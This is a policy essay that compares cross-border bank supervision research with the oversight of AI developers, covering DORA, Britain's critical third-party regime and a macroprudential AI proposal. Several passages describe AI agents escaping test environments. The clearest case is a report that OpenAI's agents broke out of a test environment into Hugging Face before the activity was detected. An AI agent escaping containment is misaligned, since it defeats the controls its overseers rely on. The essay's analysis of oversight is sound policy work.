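A home supervisor may also delay action because some of the losses will fall on foreigners. *Supervising Cross-Border Banks* (Beck, Todorov and Wagner, 2013) models how this changes the decision to step in, and tests the result on banks in which governments intervened during the financial crisis.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a troubled bank owes its depositors €100 million. If the supervisor closes it today, its assets will fetch €90 million. If it stays open, it will either recover and be worth €110 million, or fail and be worth €50 million. If everyone's gains and losses are counted, keeping it open is worthwhile only if the chance of recovery is above two-thirds.

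Now suppose that foreigners hold 80% of the deposits, residents own all the shares, and the supervisor cares only about residents. Residents get €18 million if the bank is closed, €30 million if it stays open and recovers (including €10 million for shareholders), and €10 million if it stays open and fails. The supervisor will keep the bank open whenever the chance of recovery is above 40%, because residents receive all of the shareholders' gain if it recovers, while foreigners bear most of the loss if it fails.

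Foreign shareholders have the opposite effect. If all the depositors are residents and all the shareholders are foreign, residents gain less from a recovery, and the supervisor will close the bank unless the chance of recovery is above 80%. If foreigners hold 80% of both the deposits and the shares, the two effects cancel out and the threshold returns to two-thirds. Foreign business therefore distorts the supervisor's decision only when foreigners hold a larger proportion of the deposits than of the shares, or the reverse.

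As the theory predicts, banks with larger shares of foreign deposits and assets, and a smaller share of foreign ownership, were more fragile when national authorities intervened. This suggests that supervisors had waited longer, but doesn't prove why. Such banks may have been harder to understand, or may have weakened faster once markets lost confidence. Landsbanki, with its many foreign savers and mostly Icelandic owners, had the combination the theory treats as most dangerous. Yet the Icelandic inquiry found so much ignorance among the authorities in 2007 that self-interest can't be the whole explanation.

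### The same failures at an AI developer

A developer would resemble BCCI if it registered its parent company in one country, trained its models in a second and managed its safety work from a third. Each authority might receive good documents about the local company and assume that another authority had examined the training. A college of supervisors could hear that agents were escaping from tests, as BCCI's college heard about unpaid loans, and still have no member willing to order a stop. Under a rule like the fourth Basel standard, the host country's authority would either refuse the model until a capable authority accepted responsibility for the whole developer, or oversee the developer's local business itself.

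The oversight failure at AIG could occur even with one supervisor. Suppose the law assigned a developer to a medical regulator because it sold a small diagnostic product. The regulator might examine that product thoroughly but treat an internal research group as relevant only if it endangered patients. That group could be running agents with internet access. The regulator would have legal authority over the company but few staff who knew what to ask about that research.

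The nearest equivalent to Icesave is dependence on a service that another country controls. For example, Irish hospitals might use a model that runs on American servers under American supervision. After a serious security fault, the developer might have enough safe computing capacity for only some of its customers, and the American government might tell it to serve American hospitals first. An Irish subsidiary would protect the Irish hospitals better than a branch only if it had its own servers, a working copy of the model and staff who could run it.

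A Fortis-style failure would come after years of good cooperation. American, European and British authorities might receive the same test results on a Friday and disagree about how dangerous the model was. By Monday, one could have withdrawn it, another restricted it to approved companies, and the third left it on sale because hospitals there had no replacement. The developer would have to run three versions of one service during an emergency, and a downstream provider with customers in all three places might not know which version its product was using.

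## Whether cooperation or centralisation makes banks safer

The failures of BCCI, AIG, Landsbanki and Fortis show how divided supervision can go wrong, but not how often a better arrangement would have helped. Economists have therefore studied hundreds of banks, most of which never failed, as their supervisors began to work together. Banks are generally safer when their supervisors cooperate more closely, but the largest banks benefit least, and some of the risk moves to countries outside the cooperation agreements.

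### When a joint decision is worth its cost

The theory behind much of this work is about the decision to close a weak bank. *Supranational Supervision* (Beck and Wagner, 2016) compares a national supervisor, which counts only the harm a bank's failure does at home, with a joint supervisor, which counts the harm in every country.

Suppose closing a bank today would recover €100 million. If the bank stays open, it will either recover and be worth €150 million, or fail, be worth nothing and do €100 million of damage to borrowers, savers and other banks. A supervisor that counts all the damage should keep the bank open only if the chance of recovery is above 80%. If half the damage would fall abroad and a national supervisor ignores that half, it will keep the bank open if that chance is above 75%. Banks with a 75% to 80% chance of recovery therefore stay open when they should close. For the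 same reason, national supervisors will license some banks that should never have opened.

The joint supervisor avoids this mistake, but Beck and Wagner assume that it must apply one rule everywhere. Suppose a failure does €50 million of damage in one country and €150 million in another, where firms depend more on bank loans. The right thresholds are then 75% in the first country and about 83% in the second. A joint supervisor using the average damage would set 80% in both, so it would close some banks in the first country that should stay open and leave open some in the second that should close.

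Suppose two countries rate the strictness of supervision from 1 to 10, and a common rule harms each country by the square of the gap between the rule and the strictness that country prefers. If one prefers 4 and the other 6, a common rule of 5 does 1 unit of harm to each, or 2 in total. If they prefer 2 and 8, the same rule does 9 units of harm to each, or 18 in total. Joint oversight is worth having only if it prevents more harm than the common rule causes. If it prevents 10 units, the first pair of countries is better off by 8 and the second pair is worse off by 8.

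Squaring the distance fits Beck and Wagner's model because a worse rule leads to wrong decisions about more banks, and the mistakes are more serious. When the rule is only slightly wrong, the few banks affected are those for which the decision hardly matters.

The loss from a common rule depends on whether the right decision differs between countries. In the model, two countries lose nothing from a common rule if a failure does the same total damage wherever it starts, even if they are very unequally exposed to each other's banks.

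The theory also depends heavily on assuming that a joint supervisor applies a single rule to every country. A joint supervisor that could set the right threshold for each country would always do at least as well as national supervisors. Beck and Wagner doubt that it could. A European supervisor that closed southern banks and spared equally weak northern ones would face obvious political trouble, and it might not know how much harm a bank's failure would do locally.

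Beck and Wagner also examine a compromise in which countries agree on a minimum but can be stricter. With preferences of 2 and 8, a minimum of 5 causes a loss of only 9, because the stricter country stays at 8. If the minimum also prevents harm worth 10, it is worth having even though the common rule was not. They show that, when harm crosses borders and countries differ, a well-chosen minimum is always better than purely national supervision and never worse than a common rule.

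Countries may still refuse an arrangement that is worthwhile overall. If 8 of the 10 units of harm would have fallen on the stricter country, the lenient one would gain 2 from the minimum and lose 9, so it would have no reason to sign unless the stricter country paid it at least 7. Beck and Wagner find that the country where failures do less damage may refuse a common rule when little harm crosses borders, and the other country may refuse when a great deal does. A financial centre may refuse because most of the harm from its banks' failures falls elsewhere. Small countries can gain more than large ones, even with little say over the rule, because they are exposed to so many foreign banks.

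### How banks and local supervisors respond

In Beck and Wagner's model, banks do not react to a change of supervisor, but real banks can. In *Multinational Banks and Supranational Supervision*, Calzolari, Colliard and Lóránth (2019) use another model to show that a joint supervisor solves the coordination problem and lowers the public cost of a bank's failure, as long as the bank keeps its structure. But the bank can turn a foreign subsidiary into a branch, or a branch into a subsidiary, to reduce monitoring. The paper's 2018 version adds that the bank may close its foreign business altogether. In some cases the public ends up worse off.

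Such a change can matter a great deal to customers. Landsbanki's choice of a branch, for example, made Iceland's guarantee fund responsible for British savers. But the model shows only that banks could respond in this way, not that they often do.

Centralisation may also change how local supervisors behave. In *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union*, Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2020) consider a central authority that makes the decisions but relies on local supervisors for information. If the two have different aims, the local supervisor may collect less information than it would if it made the decisions itself.

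Suppose a local supervisor would close a bank only if 20% of its loans had gone bad, while the central authority would close it at 10%. If the central authority makes the decision, the local supervisor has little reason to look hard for bad loans, because finding 12% would lead to a closure it thinks is wrong. The central authority could send its own inspectors, but it would then have to pay for a second set of local experts. Centralisation can still reduce risk if the central authority's strictness outweighs the loss of information, and only evidence can show which effect is larger.

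### Agreements among 93 countries

The broadest evidence on cooperation comes from agreements that supervisors in 93 countries signed between 1995 and 2013. *The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2022) compares banking groups that operate in different countries, since each agreement covers more of some groups' business than others'. A new agreement between Spain and Mexico, for example, might cover most of one Spanish group's foreign business and none of another's. If the first group then becomes safer than the second, the agreement may be the reason.

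Few international banks fail, so the study uses two other measures of safety. One is the Z-score, which adds a bank's capital to its average profit, both as a percentage of its assets, and divides the sum by how much its profits vary. A bank with 8% capital, average profits of 1% and a typical variation of 3 percentage points has a Z-score of 3. If the variation falls to 2 points, the score rises to 4.5. The other measure is how a bank's shares perform when the whole market is under stress.

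Cooperation between supervisors generally made banks more stable. According to Beck (2025), the improvement came from less risky assets rather than more capital. This is plausible because a supervisor can read a bank's capital from its accounts but may need a foreign colleague's help to judge its loans abroad. The effect was larger where supervisors were stricter and had better information, so an agreement between weak supervisors is unlikely to achieve much.

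The largest international banks did not become measurably safer. Beck suggests that they are harder to supervise because they are complex and because governments are expected to rescue them. They also have more places to put their risks. This is the study's least encouraging result for a government that wants to oversee a handful of very large AI developers.

Countries also choose whom to cooperate with. Those with closely linked banks and capital markets were more likely to sign an agreement, and those that differed more were less likely to, as Beck and Wagner's theory predicts. This makes the measured benefit harder to generalise. If supervisors sign agreements where they expect them to work, the same agreements may do less for countries that have stayed out. Beck and colleagues conclude that cooperation is not always desirable, even though it reduces risk.

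The data also cannot be used to rank the forms of cooperation. In *Incomplete Supervisory Coverage*, a set of slides on a later version of the data, Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner (2023) classify 31% of agreements as supervisory colleges, 30% as joint supervisors, 29% as memoranda on sharing information and 10% as memoranda on crises. But it is often hard to tell which class an agreement belongs in, so their work on shifting risk records only whether an agreement exists. That work therefore cannot show whether a college does better than a single supervisor.

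### Lending that moved outside the agreements

Supervisors sign cooperation agreements country by country, and these agreements rarely cover exactly the countries where a banking group operates. In *Supervisory cooperation and regulatory arbitrage*, Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner (2025) used 268 agreements to examine how banking groups respond to the gaps in coverage. The data cover 1995 to 2019 and include groups from 47 home countries with subsidiaries in 116 host countries.

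*Incomplete coverage in supervisory cooperation and cooperation externalities*, an earlier draft by Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, illustrates the method with the Royal Bank of Scotland. It counts the bank's subsidiaries in nine countries, of which only Mexico had a supervisory cooperation agreement with Britain in 2008. The next year Britain signed agreements with Ireland, Poland and Romania. The share of the bank's foreign assets outside Argentina that were covered by an agreement rose from 0.1% to 93%. Argentina had signed no agreement, so if the bank wanted to keep taking the same risks, it now had more reason to take them there.

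The strictest test of this compares two subsidiaries in the same host country whose parents share a home country. Both face the same local demand and the same conditions at home, but their groups own different businesses elsewhere, so a new agreement affects them differently. More lending in Argentina would not be proof on its own, because Argentine firms might have wanted more loans anyway.

Lending grew more at subsidiaries whose group had come under closer supervision elsewhere. These subsidiaries also borrowed more relative to their capital and came closer to default. The same pattern appeared in syndicated loans, which several banks make together. A group was more likely to make a loan through a subsidiary when agreements covered more of the group's other businesses, and this effect was larger for riskier loans.

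In the published article, this shifting distorts a country's foreign lending by 21% on average, or about €2 billion for a country with €10 billion of such lending. Earlier drafts gave country-level figures of 16% and 18%, calculated in somewhat different ways, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Weak supervision in the host country increased the distortion, while strict supervision reduced it. An agreement between the host and the group's home country or its other hosts also reduced it. A country outside an agreement can therefore still reduce the distortion by supervising strictly, but the risk is most likely to go to the countries least able to deal with it.

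Supervisors may cooperate partly because the risk will move elsewhere. An agreement looks more successful to its members if their banks shift risky loans to a country that did not sign. One draft of *Cooperation Externalities* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2022) estimated that countries were 26 percentage points more likely to cooperate because they ignored the harm to countries outside the agreement. Another draft put the figure at 11 points, and the published article's abstract gives none. The motive is plausible, but neither estimate is reliable.

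Agreements can also multiply for bad reasons, according to the 2022 draft. If two countries cooperate and push risk into a third, the third may sign its own agreement just to push the risk on again. Beck and colleagues suggest that countries consult the other supervisors of the same banks before signing. Including every country would close the gaps, but a common rule would then have to cover countries with very different preferences and would suit them less well.

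Borrowers in the receiving countries can benefit from the extra lending. In *Supervisory arbitrage and real effects*, Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner (2025) examined 1,617 syndicated loans to 797 firms. When a banking group came under closer supervision elsewhere, its subsidiary offered larger loans at lower interest rates. Sound firms that the bank already knew gained most, and they later invested more and earned higher profits.

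This seems to conflict with the finding that riskier loans moved more, but one study examines which subsidiary makes a loan and the other examines which firms get better terms. A subsidiary can also become riskier by borrowing heavily to lend to sound firms. Even so, the results leave some doubt about how dangerous the extra lending was. They also suggest that the receiving country has a reason to stay out of an agreement, because its firms get cheaper loans while other countries would share the harm if the group failed.

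Beck and colleagues report that cooperation agreements typically cover only about a quarter of the operations of the banking groups they affect. They know of no country that has formally ended such an agreement, so nobody has been able to test whether the risk comes back when cooperation stops.

### The euro area's single supervisor

In November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over direct supervision of the euro area's largest banks, generally those with more than €30 billion in assets. National authorities kept most day-to-day supervision of smaller banks. This is the closest that banking has come to a central supervisor for several countries, and researchers can compare banks above the size threshold with those below it.

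Beck and Wagner's theory implies that a joint supervisor suits the euro area, because banking troubles in one country affect the others that share its currency. Spain's savings banks, for example, did little business abroad, but their failure caused trouble for the whole currency area. EU countries with their own currencies have been much less keen on joint supervision.

Beck reviews three studies of the change. *The unintended consequences of the launch of the single supervisory mechanism in Europe* (Fiordelisi, Ricci and Stentella Lopes, 2017) found that banks that expected to come under the ECB lent less and raised their capital ratios, compared with banks below the size limit. *How do banks adjust to stricter supervision?* (Eber and Minoiu, 2016) studied 2012 to 2015 and found that the ECB's banks shrank and relied less on wholesale debt (money borrowed from markets and other institutions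 instead of depositors).

Both results suggest more caution, but neither shows that the caution was well directed. A bank with €5 billion of capital and €100 billion of loans can raise its capital ratio from 5% to 6.25% by cutting its loans to €80 billion. That makes the bank safer, but it harms healthy firms if they are the ones that lose credit.

*Banking supervision, monetary policy and risk-taking* (Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, 2020) used records of individual loans from 15 national credit registers to examine which firms banks cut lending to. Banks supervised by the ECB reduced lending to firms with a very high risk of default and increased it to firms that were keeping up with their payments. This is better evidence for central supervision than a smaller balance sheet, because it shows that banks distinguished good borrowers from bad ones.

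The timing makes it hard to say why the banks changed. Before taking over, the ECB inspected the banks' loans and tested how they would cope with a recession. A bank might have cut its risks to pass that examination, whoever ran it. The studies also compare large banks with smaller ones just after a crisis that had affected them differently. And because the ECB's supervisory teams include staff from national supervisors, the studies support a central authority with local help more than one working alone.

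### Federal and state examiners of the same banks

The United States offers a cleaner comparison between central and local authorities. Federal and state authorities take turns examining many state-licensed banks on a schedule fixed in advance. Both apply the same rules and give the same kind of rating. The schedule does not depend on a bank's condition, so being in trouble does not determine which examiner a bank gets.

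Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) used this rotation to compare federal and state examiners in *Inconsistent Regulators*. Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners reversed some of the downgrades when their turn came. Under federal examiners, banks also reported more bad loans, higher capital ratios and lower profits.

Where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid the government aid they had received. At least some of the leniency was therefore harmful, though federal examiners could still have been too harsh.

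Agarwal and colleagues attribute state examiners' leniency to their greater concern for the local economy, which a strict rating could hurt by making a bank lend less, and in some cases to having fewer resources. They found no support for the theory that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. Moving officials between companies, a common remedy for capture, would therefore not have removed the problem.

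The rotation does not show that the federal authority should work alone, because every bank in the comparison had both a federal and a state examiner. Each examiner knew that the other would see the same files next time. A federal examiner with no state counterpart might behave differently.

### What the results predict for AI

Under Beck and Wagner's theory, governments would have good reason to decide jointly about an AI agent that can break into computers anywhere. The harm crosses borders, and governments may have fairly similar preferences because most want to prevent it. They would have less reason to agree on a common rule about whether a lender may consider how long an applicant has lived in the country. That harm is mostly local and governments may want opposite rules, so a common rule would leave some with one they don't want and prevent little cross-border harm. Even on hacking,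 agreement could break down if a government wanted the same capability for its own intelligence agencies.

In intermediate cases, the theory favours a minimum standard that each country can exceed. For example, all members might require a developer to isolate its tests of dangerous agents, and one member might also require its own inspector to be present. The advocacy groups that want federal standards to be a floor for American states want a similar arrangement.

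The evidence on shifting risk suggests that developers would look for gaps in any agreement. Suppose the United States, the EU and Britain agreed to inspect tests of dangerous agents. A developer with a laboratory in a fourth country could run its riskiest tests there, and that country might welcome the jobs. The agreement would work better if it covered all of a developer's tests, wherever they took place, rather than only those on members' territory. Consolidated supervision covers a banking group in this way.

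Developers could also change their structure, as the banks do in Calzolari and colleagues' model. The EU's AI Office supervises the maker of a lending tool if the same business also made the underlying AI model, while national authorities supervise an independent maker. A developer that preferred a national authority could license its AI model to a separate company instead of selling the tool itself. Nobody has yet shown that a developer has done this, and tax or liability might matter more to developers than supervision. But regulators could watch for such changes by recording changes of ownership.

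Carletti and colleagues' argument applies to the Irish financial supervisor. If it suspects a problem with a tool made by the American developer, it has to collect evidence and send it to the AI Office, which has four months to say whether it will act. After a few refusals, the supervisor might stop building such cases and move its staff to work whose outcome it can decide. The AI Office would then receive fewer requests and might wrongly conclude that there were fewer problems. The European Parliament proposed letting national authorities step in, which would have given them more reason to keep investigating, but the proposal was rejected.

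The study of American examiners suggests that a central authority would be tougher than one with a local economy to protect. In AI, the same body can be both. A federal supervisor in Washington would be central compared with California's authorities, but compared with a regulator in Dublin it would resemble a state examiner, because it would have an important local industry to consider. The study therefore supports a second examiner from outside the developer's home country at least as much as it supports a single supervisor inside it.

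None of this research tests a division between one authority that oversees a product's supplier and another that oversees its user. The authorities studied all supervise banks, and they differ in territory or rank. The data therefore cannot show whether a model supervisor and a financial regulator would work well together. They also measure ordinary risk through lending, capital and ratings, so they provide little evidence about rare disasters. The relevance of the findings to AI also depends on how far AI developers resemble banks.

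A similar study of AI could compare perhaps ten American frontier developers, while the study of shifting risk drew on 119 banking groups. The rotation of American bank examiners would be easier to copy. Two authorities could take turns examining the same developer on a fixed schedule, using the same checklist, and compare the faults each found.

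## How far the banking record applies to AI

A bank supervisor can influence a subsidiary in another country through the parent that owns it. In the lending example, the American developer owns no part of the Polish firm that built the lending assistant, so some of the lessons from banking, though not all, apply less strongly to AI. Financial regulators also have newer rules for suppliers that banks depend on but don't own. For AI, these rules are in some ways a closer precedent than the Concordat.

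### Ownership and contract

The Milan bank can replace the directors of its Dublin subsidiary, read its accounts and tell it to stop making a certain kind of loan. Consolidated supervision relies on this control. If the Italian supervisor wants something changed in Dublin, it can press the parent to make the change.

The American developer can set terms of access for the Polish firm, monitor its traffic and cut the firm off, but it can't dismiss the firm's managers or order them to use better loan files.

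Suppose European banks use 50 lending tools based on the American model. The developer makes two, its subsidiary makes three, and independent firms make the other 45. Of those 45, 35 reach the model through the developer's servers and ten run on a downloaded copy. A supervisor of the developer's group could examine the group's five tools and have their design changed. It could have the model behind the 35 tools corrected, but it wouldn't see how each firm had fine-tuned or instructed the model. It could do almost nothing about the ten that run on a downloaded copy. Full oversight modelled on consolidated supervision would therefore cover a tenth of the tools, and the Polish firm's assistant would not be among them. The AI Act's same-provider rule has the same limit.

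In one respect the developer has more control than a parent bank. It can change the model behind 35 other companies' products overnight without asking them, whereas a parent can't rewrite loans its subsidiary has already made. The developer is more like a shared supplier than a parent company, because it has little authority over the firms but controls a model they all need.

A government could try to close the gap by making developers write inspection rights into their customer contracts, but developers would then have to police their own customers, some of which compete with them. An authority that wants to know how the Polish firm tests its assistant would do better to ask the firm directly.

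### Models that anyone can download

A developer releases an open-weight model by publishing its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can copy the file and run the model on their own computers. The licence may forbid some uses, but the developer cannot monitor how people use these copies or withdraw their access. If the European Commission ordered a recall, the developer could stop offering the file, but existing copies would keep working.

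A supervisor of the developer therefore has its best chance to act before the model is released. After that, the authorities that oversee products have to do the work. If the model behind the ten lending tools had a fault, financial supervisors would have to find all ten firms and have each one correct its own copy.

Downloaded copies also have advantages for a host country. The Polish firm could keep an old version indefinitely, which would make it easier to test whether an update or the bank's policy had caused a rise in refusals. No update from America could change the model's decisions without warning, and export controls like those of June 2026 could not disable the copy. A government that fears depending on a foreign supplier therefore has good reason to favour open-weight models, even though a central supervisor has the least control over them.

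### Licences, capital and closure

A bank needs a licence before it opens, so supervisors can refuse one whose structure they can't oversee. A developer in the United States or the EU needs no licence to train a frontier model, although the MONITOR Act now before Congress would require one to release it.

Licensing alone gives a supervisor limited power. Tarullo's *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* describes the early years of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which gained the power to license national banks in 1863. Its main penalty was to close a bank. Because closures reduced the supply of credit, the Office often tolerated breaches of the law, and it could not legally stop a reckless bank that met the statutory conditions. Congress gave regulators the power to stop unsafe practices and remove bank officials in 1966, and to impose fines in 1978. AI legislators can apply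 this lesson directly, because a supervisor whose only sanction was to ban a model would have the same difficulty as the early Office, since a ban would harm everybody who relied on the model.

The difference in capital is more serious. Supervisors cannot measure a model's safety directly, but Tarullo points out that nobody can measure a bank's risk of failure directly either, so regulators set limits on substitutes such as capital and liquidity. Capital also absorbs losses, which no AI test can do. A bank with €8 of capital for every €100 of assets can lose €8 before its depositors lose anything, whether the cause is fraud, bad mortgages or something nobody foresaw. Passing 1,000 hacking tests gives a model no such buffer against an attack that the tests left out.

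A bank supervisor that is unsure about a risk can demand more capital, but an AI supervisor has no equivalent. It could make a developer set money aside for victims, but that would not make a published method of attack secret again. The studies of banks' stability are also hard to apply to AI, because one of the things they measure is capital, which has no equivalent in AI.

Even with capital rules, bank supervision often disappoints. Three large American banks failed in spring 2023, and Tarullo notes that almost everybody blamed supervisors at least in part. He expects such failures to recur even under officials who believe in strong supervision. Outsiders can't easily see what examiners do, and an agency that tries to control examiners through standard procedures may discourage the judgement it needs from them. This argument doesn't depend on deposits or loans, so it also applies to a supervisor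 of AI developers.

Closing a developer would also work differently from closing a bank. Deposit insurance protects savers, and the authorities can often move accounts to another bank over a weekend, because €1,000 is worth the same at either bank. If the Polish firm had to move its assistant to another model, the assistant might decide differently, and the Irish bank would have to test it again. Nor would closing the developer remove the danger. Somebody would still have to guard the weights of its unreleased models, which its creditors might want to sell.

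### Incentives, secrecy and uneven size

A home supervisor has a reason to neglect foreigners whenever its own country receives most of the gains from a risk and other countries suffer most of the harm. This reason doesn't depend on capital or deposit insurance, so it could also arise when a developer's home country decides whether to delay a powerful model.

Secrecy is likely to be a bigger problem in AI than in banking. The Bank of England withheld information about BCCI from the US Federal Reserve, although the two countries were allies and the information concerned a bank's loans. An authority that knows how a model breaks into computers has a stronger reason to withhold its findings, and its government's intelligence agencies may insist on secrecy.

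The difference in size between a country and the foreign firm it depends on matters at least as much. Bosnia and Herzegovina accounted for 0.4% of UniCredit's business, but UniCredit owned a subsidiary there, with its own managers and capital, that the local supervisor could control. A country of similar size may depend on an American AI model only through contracts, with no local company to supervise, which would leave its regulators with less control than the Bosnian supervisor had.

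The lessons about motives and information therefore apply to AI better than bank supervisors' tools do. An AI authority can expect the same reluctance to share bad news, but it can't rely on a parent company's control over its subsidiaries or on a capital cushion.

### European oversight of critical suppliers

Banks depend on cloud companies they don't own, and the failure of one such company could disrupt many banks at once. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, known as DORA, has covered these suppliers since January 2025. Three European authorities, one each for banking, insurance and securities markets, decide which suppliers are critical. They start from registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They then consider how much harm a supplier's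 failure would do, whether firms use the supplier for essential work and how easily they could replace it. A supplier can contest its designation in writing before the decision becomes final, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025).

One of the three European Supervisory Authorities leads oversight of each designated supplier, working with a joint examination team that includes staff from national supervisors. The European Central Bank also contributes a dedicated team, according to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026). PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the three authorities' own staff for this work at about 30. The list has 19 suppliers, so that is fewer than two people per supplier, compared with the 15 to 20 that the Federal Reserve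 assigned to each of the largest American banks in 2014.

The lead overseer can demand documents, question staff, inspect premises and recommend changes. Under the act, as published in the law firm Elvinger Hoss Prussen's edition, *DORA (Digital Operational Resilience Act)* (2026), the supplier has 60 days to say whether it will follow a recommendation or to explain why it won't. If its explanation is inadequate, the lead overseer can make the refusal public. The lead overseer can also impose daily penalties of up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover on a supplier that obstructs an investigation, but not on one that rejects a recommendation. As a last resort, national supervisors can make banks suspend or end their use of the service.

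DORA thus lets regulators get information about the supplier, but their strongest power is still over its customers. If the American developer were on the list, the lead overseer could find out how it tests updates and recommend that it warn banks before each one. If the developer refused, the Irish supervisor could tell the bank to stop using the service, but losing customers in one small country might matter little to the developer.

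DORA also covers only some of the faults in the lending example, because it is mainly about the security and continuity of technology. It would clearly cover an outage or a leak of borrowers' records, but it might not cover a model that has no technical faults and treats recent arrivals unfairly.

Suppliers based outside the EU remain difficult to supervise. Financial firms may use a critical supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation. The subsidiary gives regulators a local company to deal with, but it may employ salespeople and lawyers rather than the engineers who train the model. To inspect premises abroad, the lead overseer needs the supplier's consent and must give the foreign authority a chance to object. In January 2026 risk managers doubted how much control EU regulators would have over American cloud companies (Clancy and Pielichata,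 2026, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*).

No specialist AI developer was on the list by early December 2026. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December expected such companies to meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said AI companies had shown interest in joining. A supplier can volunteer for designation, and may do so because it expects banks to trust it more.

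The list does include Google Cloud, which belongs to the same group as Google DeepMind, and Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models. The lead overseers can therefore examine some of the services through which banks obtain frontier models, but this doesn't give them general oversight of how Google DeepMind or OpenAI trains a model or isolates its tests.

### Britain's critical third parties

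The British regime arose from a similar worry about cloud computing. In 2021, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that relying on a few suppliers could threaten financial stability unless their resilience was overseen more directly (HM Treasury, 2024). A 2023 law lets the Treasury designate critical third parties, which the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority then oversee together.

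The first four firms designated as critical third parties were all cloud and technology companies, and their designations took effect on 13 July 2026. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is a specialist AI developer, and the Treasury expects the total to stay small. Oversight applies only to the services that matter to the financial system, so an AI developer on the list would not have to open all its research to bank regulators.

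Within those limits, British regulators have stronger powers than the EU's lead overseers because they can impose binding requirements on the supplier itself. They can require it to test how a service would cope with severe disruption, report incidents in stages and pay for reviews by outside experts, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*.

Britain may soon have grounds to add an AI developer to the companies it designates. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found third-party AI in 53% of the AI systems that matter most to financial firms (Wraight 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). But designation would depend on how many firms rely on the same developer, which that figure doesn't measure.

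In January 2026, British and EU authorities signed a memorandum on cooperating over critical suppliers. It is a modest counterpart to a supervisory college and suggests that financial regulators can coordinate across borders without a parent company to supervise. It is too new to show whether they will share bad news with each other.

### Mythos and the banks

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave access only to selected organisations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large American banks to a meeting about the danger. They had great influence over the banks, but neither the Treasury nor the Federal Reserve supervised Anthropic. A bank supervisor could tell a bank to repair its systems faster, but could not make Anthropic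 delay the model or give a particular bank access to test its defences.

European authorities also acted through financial firms. The European Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI on 7 July, and a supervisory statement then set out what financial firms should do about technology risks from frontier models. According to Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), the statement places no new legal duties on the models' developers. Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA* reports that in November the European Central Bank advised financial firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and to arrange alternatives.

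This was a sensible use of the sector regulators' powers. An attacker with a similar model needs a flaw in a bank's software, and the bank or its software supplier can fix that flaw no matter who built the model. In this case, the regulators could reduce the harm without controlling the developer.

But they depended on Anthropic to warn them and to restrict access in the meantime. A less careful developer might have released the model to everybody at once, and banks would have learned of the danger at the same time as attackers. A model supervisor with standing access could have given financial regulators earlier notice, though it would have needed permission to share what it knew. The banks had not finished their repairs by the end of the year. In December, speakers were still urging European authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on large technology companies' slow repair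 of flaws, according to Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*.

### Bank-style buffers for internal AI

Wills's proposal and the FINRA plan draw on the oversight of individual firms. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) draws on macroprudential regulation, which deals with risks that build up across the whole financial system. A method for bypassing one company's safeguards might work on similar systems at several others before any of them could respond, and an authority that examined one developer at a time might not notice the pattern.

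Mehta's scheme covers AI that developers use inside their own companies, because it is often more capable than anything on sale and the law mostly does not cover it. Developers and outside testers would report dangerous abilities, security breaches and signs of losing control to a government coordinator, who would pass each report to a group of specialists with a prepared plan. This part of the scheme does not depend on the comparison with bank capital, and it addresses a weakness in how warnings are handled now. OpenAI had alerts about its agents before they broke into Hugging Face, but no outside authority received them.

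The other part would use three scores to decide how strictly a developer must control each system. The main one, effective compute-at-risk, is the computing power used in training multiplied by two numbers between 0 and 1, one for the system's autonomy and one for its reach, meaning the share of other systems and users it could affect. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train and scores 0.8 for autonomy and 0.5 for reach would have an effective compute-at-risk of 4 × 10²⁵. If the developer isolates the model and its reach falls to 0.01, the result falls to 8 × 10²³, a fiftieth as much.

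A second score counts hours of expert testing and gives more weight to independent testers with good access. In Mehta's illustrative figures, an hour with full access to the model counts five times as much as an hour spent only sending it questions. The third score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Poor results would lead to stronger isolation, more audits or slower deployment, much as a bank must hold more capital against riskier assets.

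An obvious problem with the score for reach is that the reach of OpenAI's agents would have looked small just before they escaped, because they were in a test environment that was supposed to contain them. Mehta anticipates part of this objection by setting a minimum reach for very capable models and having the coordinator recalculate a model's score when its reach changes. But the coordinator can't recalculate until it learns of the change, and even OpenAI took until six days after the break-in ended to detect the activity that led it to alert Hugging Face.

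Another weakness, which affects the scheme's central purpose, is that Mehta measures autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems of the day. If every developer doubled the autonomy of its agents, the autonomy scores would stay the same, even though the industry had become more dangerous. Mehta would also watch dangerous-capability tests and trends in benchmark results, which might reveal the change, but fixed definitions of autonomy would do so more reliably.

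Mehta would add a stricter tier for developers whose failure could harm the whole AI sector, modelled on the international list of systemically important banks. Such a tier fits an industry with a few dominant developers, and it could cover their use of AI in unreleased research. But deciding which companies belong in it is partly political. The United States tightened its approach to designating large financial companies in 2023, and a 2026 proposal would partly reverse that change.

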